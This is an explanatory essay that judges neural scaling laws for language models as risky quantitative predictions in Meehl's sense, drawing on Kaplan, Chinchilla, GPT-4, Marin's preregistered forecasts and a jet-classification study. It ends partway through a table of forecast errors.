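# Neural Scaling Laws as Risky Quantitative Predictions

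## What a scaling law claims and what makes a prediction risky

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to the size of its training run. Researchers obtain one by training a series of small models, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known curves are for language models and come from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, whose version is known as Chinchilla. Developers use these curves to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on before they commit money to a run. They can also use a curve to predict the error of a run before it finishes, as OpenAI did for its 2023 model GPT-4. If the measured error differs from the prediction, the formula was wrong, and few claims in machine learning carry that risk.

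### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a program that takes some text and estimates which token comes next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. The model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set by training, and large models have billions of them. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, describe the training loop. The model starts with random parameters and makes a prediction, a loss function scores the prediction, and a learning algorithm uses the score to update the parameters. This repeats until some stopping point. The developers then test the model on text they held back, to find out whether it has learned something general or memorised its training data. Nobody needs to label the text, because the right answer after "the cat jumped on the" is whatever word came next in the document.

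A language model's loss is the average error of its next-token predictions, and lower is better. For each token, the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it 0.01. An average loss of 2.70 over a long text corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.07 on the right token, and a loss of 2.20 to about 0.11. Some papers call this quantity log-perplexity.

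Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. Every token passes through the whole model, so compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The same compute could train a model twice as large on half as many tokens. The compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute.

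### The formula

Many scaling laws for compute take this general form:

L(C) = c + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute. The constant c is the floor, or irreducible loss, which according to the formula remains at any scale. One usual reading is that text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would often fail to predict what comes next. The rest of the loss, a·C^(−b), is a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies this part by a fixed factor. The scale factor a is the size of this part when C equals 1, so it depends on the units of compute. The exponent b sets how fast this part shrinks as compute grows, and it is the same in any units.

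A hypothetical scaling law might have a floor of 1.7, a scale factor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.15, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest run then has a loss of 2.70. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 0.71, giving a loss of 2.41. A hundred times the compute halves the removable part, giving a loss of 2.20. With an exponent of 0.30, ten times the compute would halve it. The loss reduction per operation falls quickly as compute grows. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.29, while the second lowers it by 0.21 and takes ten times as much additional compute.

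The table compares this law with a plain power law that has no floor and passes through the losses at 1 and 10.

| Compute | Removable part of the loss | Loss with a floor of 1.7 | Loss with no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 1.92 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 1.71 |

Between 1 and 10 units, the two curves differ by less than 0.01. An analyst with only small, slightly noisy runs could not tell them apart. Yet the first curve has an exponent of 0.15 and the second about 0.05, so an exponent means little without the functional form, the type of equation the analyst chose before estimating the constants. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report exponents with magnitudes from 0.07 to 0.35 across vision, language and audio tasks, but they write the law without a floor, so those figures are not directly comparable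 with exponents from a formula that has one.

The formula also holds only for one training recipe and one way of splitting compute between parameters and text, though neither appears in it. The recipe is the set of rules that determine learning rate, batch size, architecture and data mix at each scale. A developer who changes the recipe while scaling up has no reason to expect the next point to lie on the curve.

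### Meehl on weak and strong predictions

Paul Meehl, a psychologist and philosopher of science at the University of Minnesota, spent decades studying when a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. He criticized how his own field tested theories. A psychologist would derive from a theory that one group should score higher than another, find a statistically significant difference in that direction, and count the theory as supported. Such a prediction is called directional because it specifies the sign of a difference but not its size.

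Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that such a success is very weak evidence for a theory. The significance test sets out to reject the hypothesis of exactly no difference, which he thought was practically always false in psychology because everything about a person is connected to everything else, however faintly. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, covering 45 assorted variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91 per cent of the pairs of variables showed a statistically significant association. If there is practically always a difference, it must point one way or the other. Meehl then imagined drawing theories at random from one urn and experiments from another. The theories would have no connection with the experiments, yet they would predict the right direction half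 the time.

Better experiments make it easier for a worthless theory to pass a significance test. With a small sample and poor instruments, the theory usually fails because noise hides whatever difference there is. As the sample grows and the instruments improve, the test detects smaller differences, and the theory's chance of passing climbs towards one half.

Meehl found the reverse in physics. A physical theory typically predicts a value, or at least the form of a function with some constants left to fit, and the experimenter tests whether the observations deviate from that prediction. More precise measurement narrows the range of observations that agree with the prediction. A worthless theory might pass a crude test, but its chance of passing shrinks towards zero as precision grows, so passing a more precise test is stronger evidence for the theory.

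Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, illustrates the difference with weather forecasts. Suppose his theory of climate predicts rain sometime next April. If it rains, nobody is impressed. If the theory correctly predicts rain on 7 of the 30 days, people may still put it down to luck. If it correctly names the 7 days, they start to take an interest. If it also predicts the inches of rain for each day within a reasonable tolerance, the theory must have some merit. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, states the principle as a condition that the predicted observation should be improbable if one sets the theory aside. A prediction that meets this condition is risky because it would probably fail if the theory or formula behind it were false.

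"The larger model will have a lower loss" is a directional prediction, comparable to predicting an April shower. It is safer than Meehl's coin toss, since practically everyone in the field expects it with or without a formula. Ten such successes in a row add little, unlike ten correctly predicted independent coin tosses, because any account of machine learning would lead one to expect them. "The loss will follow a decreasing power law" is a stronger prediction because it specifies the curve's shape. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this the weak scaling hypothesis and judge it easy to falsify, since the loss would only have to stop falling. By contrast, they judge the claim that new abilities appear unpredictably as the loss drops to be unfalsifiable as it stands, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. A forecast that the run at 100 units will have a loss of 2.20, give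 or take 0.02, is more specific than the directional and power-law predictions and corresponds to predicting the inches of rain.

The comparison with physics is limited because Meehl was writing about explanatory theories. In the same 1990 paper, he exempted from most of his criticism "purely technological generalizations", such as the finding that a certain sign on the Rorschach inkblot test goes with a risk of suicide. A fitted scaling law looks more like the inkblot sign than like a theory of gravity. Its constants come from earlier runs, and, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, it may summarise behaviour without a complete causal mechanism. A correct forecast is therefore good evidence that the formula can be trusted for the next run of the same kind, but much weaker evidence for any particular explanation of why the loss falls as it does.

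### Four questions for a forecast

Meehl's argument reduces to four questions that one can put to any forecast about a training run.

1. Did the forecaster fix the number before anyone knew the result?
2. How wide was the range of plausible outcomes?
3. Would a rival formula have given the same number?
4. What result would have counted as failure?

Agreement with points already used in the fit involves no risk, because a formula with three constants is very flexible. Take any three losses at 1, 10 and 100 units in which the second drop is smaller than the first, and some choice of floor, scale factor and exponent will pass exactly through all of them. A preregistered forecast, published before the result is known, carries the most risk. Many cases lie between the two. For example, an analyst may fit the curve to small runs and compare it with a large run that had finished long before. The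 large run did not shape the constants, but the analyst may have chosen the functional form with that result in mind.

The range of plausible outcomes matters because raw accuracy can mislead. Suppose that the run at 100 units reaches a loss of 2.25 against a forecast of 2.20, an error of about 2 per cent. Someone who had seen only the losses of 2.70 and 2.41, and who knew that returns diminish, would already have expected something between 2.41 (no further gain) and 2.12 (the same gain again). Even guessing no further gain would miss by only 7 per cent. The forecast's error of 0.05 is about a sixth of the plausible range of 0.29. Meehl made the same point in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), writing that what counts is "the size of the error in relationship to the Spielraum", his German term for the range of values considered reasonable beforehand.

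He also proposed an index, set out in Nalborczyk's *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, that multiplies two numbers, closeness and intolerance. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the miss to the plausible range, where the miss is the distance from the observation to the nearest edge of the predicted interval. Intolerance is 1 minus the ratio of the interval's width to the plausible range. For the forecast of 2.18 to 2.22 and an observation of 2.25, closeness is 0.90, intolerance is 0.86 and the index is about 0.77. An ordinary directional prediction allows half the range, so it scores at most 0.5. "The loss will be below 2.41" allows the whole range in this example and scores zero. The index is useful because a narrow forecast that just misses can score higher than a vague one that comes true. The scores depend on the choice of range, which reasonable people will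 make differently, so the index is better for comparing forecasts than for grading a single one.

The table above contains the numbers needed for the third question. At 100 units, the formula with a floor gives 2.20 and the one without gives 2.15, so a result of 2.20 favours the first only if the loss varies by clearly less than 0.05 from one run to the next. Better measurement makes this test harder to pass, as Meehl argued it does in physics. At 10,000 units the gap is 0.24, and even a rough measurement would distinguish the two formulas. The gap grows with the extrapolation ratio, which is how many times more compute the forecast run used than the largest run in the fit. A forecast at twice the compute is almost bound to succeed under any smooth curve. Karl Popper, whose philosophy of science Meehl largely followed, admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity for a related reason.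 In a passage that *Heads I win, tails you lose?* quotes, Popper noted that the theory was incompatible with results "which everybody before Einstein would have expected".

Failure is hard to define because no theory yields a prediction alone. Meehl wrote in 1978 that a prediction follows from the theory together with auxiliary assumptions and the conditions of the experiment, so a wrong prediction shows only that something in the package is false. In a training run, the package consists of the formula, the recipe, the data and the absence of bugs. If the loss at 100 units is 2.35, the developer can blame a badly chosen learning rate, sometimes correctly, and keep the formula. Meehl accepted that scientists do this all the time. He also held that a precise success supports the whole package, since two unrelated errors would otherwise have to cancel out. But in *Appraising and Amending Theories*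 he allowed scientists to defend a theory this way only if it had a record of risky successes.

Two habits would make a scaling law almost impossible to refute. The first is refitting the floor. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin say a flattening loss would falsify the power law, but a formula with a floor already predicts flattening, so an analyst who sees an early plateau can raise the floor. The second is treating every loss above the curve as a bug and rerunning until the loss matches the prediction, which means the match no longer tests the law. A forecaster can prevent both by writing down the interval, recipe and data beforehand and judging the prediction by the first completed run.

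## Curves fitted to sweeps of small training runs

To fit a scaling law, researchers run a sweep, training small models at many combinations of model size and dataset size. An optimiser then searches for the constants that bring the chosen equation closest to the final losses. Each run typically costs hundreds or thousands of times less than the large run the developer wants to plan.

To measure the effect of one quantity, researchers have to make sure that nothing else limits the result. More data helps only if the model is large enough to learn from it, and a larger model helps only if there is enough text to train it.

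### Power laws without a floor

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu varied the amount of training data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset and cut it into subsets that each had about twice as much data as the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset they searched for the model size and settings with the lowest error on held-out data, so every point on their curves is the best model they found. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

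In every domain the error fell as a power law of the amount of data. The exponent was about 0.30 for speech, 0.31 for images (counting only the model's first guess), 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for language models that predict whole words. Ten times the data halves the errors in speech recognition but lowers the language model's loss by only 14 per cent. Two quite different designs of language model had exponents within about 1 per cent of each other, so changing the design moved the whole curve up or down while barely changing its steepness. The theory of the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody had derived the measured values from theory.

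The power law held only in the middle of the curve. Image classifiers with fewer than about 25 pictures per class did no better than random guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected error to level off at an irreducible minimum on large datasets, but they saw this only in toy problems. When their language models began to drift above the line on larger datasets, they tuned the settings harder, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This was sensible engineering, but it means the points for the largest datasets lie near the line partly because the models were tuned to match it.

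Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted one power law to each of three quantities:

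L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding token embeddings. D is the number of training tokens, and C is compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). The compute law assumes that the developer splits compute optimally between model size and data.

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 after the first tenfold increase, 2.38 after the second and 2.12 after the third. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. According to these fits, most of each increase should go into the model, with ten times the compute used to train a model roughly five times as large on only about twice as many tokens.

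None of the three formulas has a floor, so each implies that the loss would eventually approach zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not be right, since text is partly unpredictable, but they saw no flattening in their runs. They did calculate where their laws must fail. Under their split of compute between model size and data, data grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. This happens at around 10,000 petaflop-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They also cautioned that, without a theory, they could not easily tell when to trust the laws.

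### Adding the floor

A largely overlapping team at OpenAI then tried other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained Transformers on images, video, captioned pictures and computer-generated mathematics problems. A pure power law no longer sufficed, so they added a floor:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is either model size or compute, and L∞ is the floor. Separate fits for model size and compute give two estimates of each floor. The figures below are losses per token. The mathematics row is for test problems harder than the training ones.

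| Data | Floor from model size | Floor from compute | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.12 | 3.13 | 0.19 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 | 0.10 |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Language | none | none | 0.048 |

The two estimates agree closely for images but differ by a factor of two for mathematics, where the team suspected a side effect of a training setting called weight decay. Henighan and colleagues took the floor to be the entropy of the data, its inherent unpredictability. This assumes that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would model the data perfectly.

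A fitted floor is more trustworthy the closer the runs came to it. For the 8×8 images, models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of the floor for a whole image, out of a total of 602 (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). By the fitted formula, 1,900 petaflop-days would bring the gap down to one nat. Reaching the same gap for the 32×32 images would take 2.7 × 10^26 petaflop-days, which is not feasible, so that floor is extrapolated far beyond the runs. For language, even the losses of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, were not enough to estimate a meaningful floor.

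### Sweeps at fixed compute

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues ran a sweep at fixed compute. They set nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 operations, and within each they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger models fewer tokens to keep total compute the same. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a valley, because small models lack capacity and large ones were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, then fitted a power law to the nine lowest points. The best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51,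 where C is training compute. A separate estimate, based on the model with the lowest loss at each point along the training curves, gave 0.50 for both. The equivalent exponents from Kaplan and colleagues were 0.73 and 0.27.

Their remaining method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, the second term is the loss added by finite model size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or 2.58. Training compute C is about 6ND, so the optimal model size grows as C^(β/(α + β)), and the paper estimates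 this exponent at 0.46. Later re-analyses revised some of the fitted constants.

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement with Kaplan's team. The earlier sweep had used one learning-rate schedule for all run lengths, which made short runs look worse than necessary, and many of its models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann's team tested the two rules at a training budget of 10^21 operations, where Kaplan's fit called for 4.7 billion parameters and theirs for 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss. This is a good test of one formula against the other, although the budget lay inside the range they had already swept.

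DeepMind tested the fits outside that range with Chinchilla. It had earlier trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens, using about 190 times the compute of the largest of the nine budgets. The new fits put the best model size for that compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters, so the team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher. The prediction was directional, but it carried some risk because Kaplan's rule implied a model larger than Gopher. The comparison was also confounded, because Chinchilla used a different optimiser and stored its parameters at higher precision, and those changes alone lowered the loss in a test on a 680-million-parameter model.

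Hoffmann's three methods also produced different estimates from largely the same runs. The table gives the recommended number of tokens under each method for a model of a given size.

| Parameters | Training curves | Fixed compute | Loss formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,426 trillion |

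The highest recommendation is about a third above the lowest at one billion parameters, which is well inside the sweep, but more than six times the lowest at 10 trillion.

### What a good fit shows

A good fit shows that the loss changes smoothly with scale within the sweep. Hoffmann's formula summarises more than 400 runs with five constants, which it could not do if the loss varied erratically as models grew. A developer can therefore interpolate within the sweep with some confidence. But the optimiser chose the constants to match these same losses, so the good fit is not the risky test that Meehl asked for.

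A good fit is usually shown as a straight line on logarithmic axes, where a power law without a floor is exactly straight. A gentle bend in the line is easy to miss because a language model's loss changes so little. Kaplan and colleagues reported that their compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, but with an exponent of 0.05 the loss falls by a factor of only 2.5 over that range.

A floor in the loss bends the curve on logarithmic axes. For a law with floor c and exponent b, the slope at loss L is b times the removable share of the loss, (L − c)/L. Under the hypothetical law with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.15, the slope falls from 0.056 at the smallest run to 0.019 at ten thousand times the compute. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two. Henighan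 and colleagues subtracted a fitted floor in their plots. This straightens the line, but partly because the fit selects the floor that makes the remainder look most like a power law.

Analysts also choose which runs to include in a fit and how much weight to give them. Kaplan's team excluded one-layer networks because the data has a visible lump at the transition to two layers. Hoffmann's team chose a fitting method that treats many of the smallest runs as outliers, after finding that giving them more weight led to poor predictions of larger runs held out of the fit. They also found that the curve of best losses bends, since straight lines through its first, middle and last thirds had different slopes, but they left the bend for future work.

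Other equations can describe the same sort of data. Sun and colleagues concluded in 2017 that image-classification accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, which Hestness and colleagues found somewhat surprising. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) describes a proposal that joins a quadratic curve for small datasets to a straight line for larger ones. Kaplan's team acknowledged that formulas very similar to their joint equation for N and D were possible, and said they preferred theirs mainly because it fit well.

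Power laws fit much better than some alternatives. Barkeshli and colleagues compared each of their fits with an exponential curve that also had a floor. For loss against data, the squared error of the power law was 50 to 100 times smaller. This is a weak test, though, because an exponential flattens out much sooner than these losses do. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that a small neural network trained to predict the loss from N and D was significantly more accurate than the Chinchilla formula, including on held-out points. Chinchilla's formula is therefore a convenient summary of a sweep, but its good fit gives little reason to think that the loss consists of those three terms.

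### Judging formulas by extrapolation

Many curves can pass through the same points, so one can compare them by how well they predict points left out of the fit. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reported good extrapolation accuracy for a fitted function of model and data size. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that everyone should test extrapolation, and that most published work had reported only the best-fitting constants.

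Their main example is an image model. For the fit, they trained it on up to 500 million examples and measured its error at recognising new categories from ten pictures each. They fitted a power law with a floor five times, fixing the exponent at a different value from 0.24 to 0.40 each time and letting the other constants adjust. The five curves nearly coincide. An exponent of 0.24 gives the best fit, but 0.40 best predicts the error between one and two billion examples. The difference matters for planning, because ten times the data would leave 58 per cent of the removable error if the exponent is 0.24 and 40 per cent if it is 0.40. The value of 0.40 has not itself been tested, however, because the later points were used to choose it.

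Alabdulmohsin and colleagues then compared four formulas:

- a plain power law
- a power law with a floor
- a variant used for translation, which adds a constant to 1/x before raising it to a power
- their own formula, (ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = βx^c, where ε is the error, ε∞ the floor and ε₀ the error of random guessing

Setting α to zero in their formula gives the power law with a floor. With a positive α, the curve can start flat near random guessing and become a power law later. They tested the formula on an artificial problem with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, so they knew the true floor. The power law with a floor was accurate only when they discarded all the early points, while their formula was accurate with or without them.

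For the main comparison they used 72 image-classification tasks, five translation tasks, five language-modelling tasks and ten other language tests. They fitted each formula to the lower half of each learning curve and measured its error on the upper half. Their formula extrapolated more accurately than the other three across these domains. It has one more adjustable constant than the power law with a floor, which makes a close fit easier but often makes extrapolation worse, so its accuracy on the upper half is more informative than a closer fit to the lower half would have been.

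The test was still easy. All the runs had finished before the comparison began, only five of the tasks were language modelling, and predicting the upper half of a learning curve means extrapolating to at most twice the largest point in the fit.

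## Forecasts made before the large run finished

A developer planning a large run needs to extrapolate much further than Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did, because the run may use thousands of times more compute than any model in the sweep. The forecast is useful only if it comes before the run ends. OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. In 2026, an open project called Marin made several more, and a group of physicists made five for models of particle collisions.

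### GPT-4

OpenAI could not tune GPT-4's settings by trial and error, because a run of that size is too expensive to repeat. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company instead built training software and optimisation methods that behave predictably across a wide range of scales, so that what worked on small models would carry over to the large one. It then used a loss forecast to check that they had carried over.

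OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. It measured each model's final loss on a dataset drawn from its internal code and fitted L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute. Henighan and colleagues had used the same power law with a floor. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI extrapolated the curve to GPT-4's compute shortly after the run started, using no partial results from it. When the run finished, OpenAI reported that the curve had predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

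The internal code was a sensible test because it was not in the training set, so GPT-4 could not have lowered its loss by memorising it. OpenAI preferred loss to other measures because loss tends to be less noisy across different amounts of compute, which makes a departure from the curve easier to see.

Extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 makes this a severe test, at least in principle. The two example formulas, with and without a floor, diverged by 0.24 over an extrapolation of only 1,000 times. An analyst who had chosen the wrong type of formula for GPT-4 would probably have made a large error.

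Outsiders cannot check how close the forecast came. The report's text gives no values for a, b and c, no losses and no prediction error. Its chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so the absolute amounts are missing too. OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. The test text is private. OpenAI published the forecast only together with the result, so outsiders must rely on the company's account of when the forecast was made.

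To check the forecast of GPT-4's loss, an outsider would need a dated copy of the forecast, the compute and loss of each smaller run, and a way to measure GPT-4's loss on the same text. Even then, they would not know how many forecasts OpenAI had made. A team that predicted the loss on five datasets and reported only the best match would produce the same kind of chart.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, and wrote that it hoped registering predictions before training would become a common goal in the field. Three years later, Marin was publicly registering predictions before its training runs.

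### Marin's preregistered forecasts

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024 to train language models in the open. The project releases its code, data recipes and training checkpoints. For big runs, the team preregisters a forecast and then streams the run live (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

In May 2026 Marin published Delphi, a suite of language models built around a scaling law. Its grid starts at 3 × 10^18 operations and has models of different sizes at each compute budget, like Hoffmann's sweep at fixed compute. The largest run used 10^23 operations to train a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Marin preregistered a forecast for that run from a law fitted with 300 times less compute, and the final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast. Outsiders can repeat the exercise, because the team has released the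 models, the data behind each chart and links to the training logs. The team also trained the held-out models at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations from several random seeds. Those repeats show how much the loss varies by chance, which is needed to tell a small miss from noise.

The forecast depends on the training recipe as much as on the formula. Hoffmann's team had faulted Kaplan's sweep for using the same learning-rate schedule at every run length. The Delphi recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs, multiplying it by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For 600 billion tokens, this factor alone cuts the rate to 19 per cent of its reference value. The optimiser also keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, so it needs no weight decay, which Henighan and colleagues suspected had distorted one of their floors.

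Marin's later forecasts were for mixture-of-experts models. Some layers of such a model contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* that this design is attractive because the total number of parameters can grow without a proportional increase in compute per token. That compute depends mainly on the active parameters, the ones that process a given token.

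In April 2026 the team launched a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and trained it on one trillion tokens. The run took about 10^23 operations, as many as the largest Delphi run, and the preregistered loss was 2.252. Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026) reproduces part of Percy Liang's announcement from late May, with a summary describing the run as beating the forecast. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports a result within 1 per cent of the prediction, or a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.27. He also credits the new recipe with a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe, so the Delphi curve would have given the wrong loss for this run even though the compute was the same.

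Snowball, the next model, has 67 billion parameters, of which only 2 billion are active. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes it as heavily overtrained, on ten trillion tokens, or 5,000 for each active parameter, against 20 for Chinchilla. Overtraining moves the forecast away from the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens, so the forecast depends mostly on the term for model size. In Hoffmann's formula, limited size adds 0.08 to Chinchilla's loss and limited data adds 0.16. For a dense model with 2 billion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, the same formula gives 0.28 and 0.09. A sweep of compute-optimal runs alone would provide little evidence about such a model.

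Dial reports that Snowball also finished within 1 per cent of its loss target, with no spikes in the loss. During the run, the team changed the data mixture and extended the context, the amount of text the model can use at once, from about 8,000 to 65,000 tokens. Snowball's data contained more code than the 129B model's, and code is easier to predict, so the two final losses are not directly comparable.

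The largest forecast so far is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion training tokens. The run needs about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of six per active parameter per token, or about 20 times as many as Snowball needed. Hall lists the scaling runs and the registration of the predictions among the preparations for the mid-August 2026 launch. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), dated 2 September, announced that the team had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark that measures a model's loss on text from many sources. The prediction came from runs 300 times smaller, which would be around 8 × 10^21 operations.

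The team expected to finish on 1 December, but pretraining ended on 5 November. A search found neither the forecast value nor the final Paloma loss, both of which should be in Marin's public run tracker, so the run cannot yet confirm or contradict the forecast. Four days after the run ended, Dial published its full training loss curve, but that curve can't be used to check the Paloma forecast because it measures loss on a data mixture that changed during the run.

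### A forecast outside language

High-energy proton collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know which process produced each one. Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, trained transformers that take the particles in a jet as tokens and assign the jet to one of 210 classes. The loss is the average error in classifying jets rather than in predicting the next word. Earlier scaling studies of jets fitted their laws to all the available runs, so they contained no forecast.

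Uslu and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to 136 points. Each point was the lowest loss they obtained for one combination of compute budget and model size, across several learning rates and random seeds. The largest budget in the fit was 3 × 10^18 operations. They then trained five larger models, with 16 million to 397 million parameters and up to 113 times that compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26 per cent on average and 0.66 per cent at most. They published the predictions and the results in the same paper, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first, but the paper reports every number.

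The five results are only partly independent. All five models made about 2.8 passes over the same corpus of one billion jets, so the formula's data term is identical for each and only the model-size term varies. The data term makes up more than nine tenths of the predicted loss, so the paper tests the most important part of its formula at only one new amount of data. That test was still demanding, because every run used to fit the formula had made less than one pass over the corpus. The forecast was right even though the formula treats a repeated jet like a new one.

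The successful forecast also did not establish the value of the floor. Uslu and colleagues found that floors anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 fitted their small runs about equally well, and they used a value close to zero for the predictions. If a formula with a floor of 0.2 is matched to theirs in level and slope at the middle of the sweep, the two differ by only about 0.006 at the amount of data in the five large runs. That is close to the largest forecast error, 0.005, so much larger runs would be needed to choose between them.

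### Scoring a miss against the predicted fall

An error of 0.2 per cent of the loss looks small because most of the loss was never in doubt. Meehl advised comparing the error with the range of results that seemed possible beforehand. A simple version is to divide the error by the fall in loss that the formula predicted between the largest run used in the fit and the forecast run.

If the largest run used to fit the hypothetical law is the one at 1 unit of compute, its loss is 2.70. At 300 units the removable part of the loss is 300^(−0.15), or 0.425, so the forecast loss is about 2.13, a fall of about 0.575. A miss of 0.2 per cent of the final loss is a little over 0.004, or about 0.7 per cent of the fall. A miss of 1 per cent is 0.021, or 3.7 per cent of the fall. Both scores are good, since a forecast of no improvement would miss by 27 per cent of the final loss.

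A better test is to compare the forecast with what rival formulas would have predicted. Suppose the sweep also includes a run at 0.1 units, where the law gives a loss of 3.11. A plain power law through the two losses 3.11 and 2.70 predicts 1.90 at 300 units, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute predicts 1.68. These miss by 11 and 21 per cent, so a forecaster who landed within 1 per cent could hardly have used either. The size of these misses depends on the invented constants, and a law with a lower floor would bend less and be harder to tell from its rivals. Still, a wrong equation can build up a large error when extrapolated over a ratio of 300, and this is the main reason to take the Delphi result seriously.

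The score depends on the compute ratio as well as the miss. In the same example, a 1 per cent miss at ten times the compute is 8 per cent of the predicted fall, more than twice the share for the same miss at 300 times. "Within 1 per cent" is therefore not enough to score the forecasts for the 129B and Snowball runs. A reader would also have to look up the size of the runs behind each forecast in Marin's public records.

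The particle-physics numbers are complete enough to score properly. The fitted formula gives a loss of about 0.83 for a ten-million-parameter model after one pass over the corpus, which would use the largest budget in the fit. The last column of the table divides each forecast's error by the predicted drop in loss from 0.83.

| Parameters | Compute relative to largest run in fit | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Miss as share of predicted fall |
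|---|---|---|---|---|
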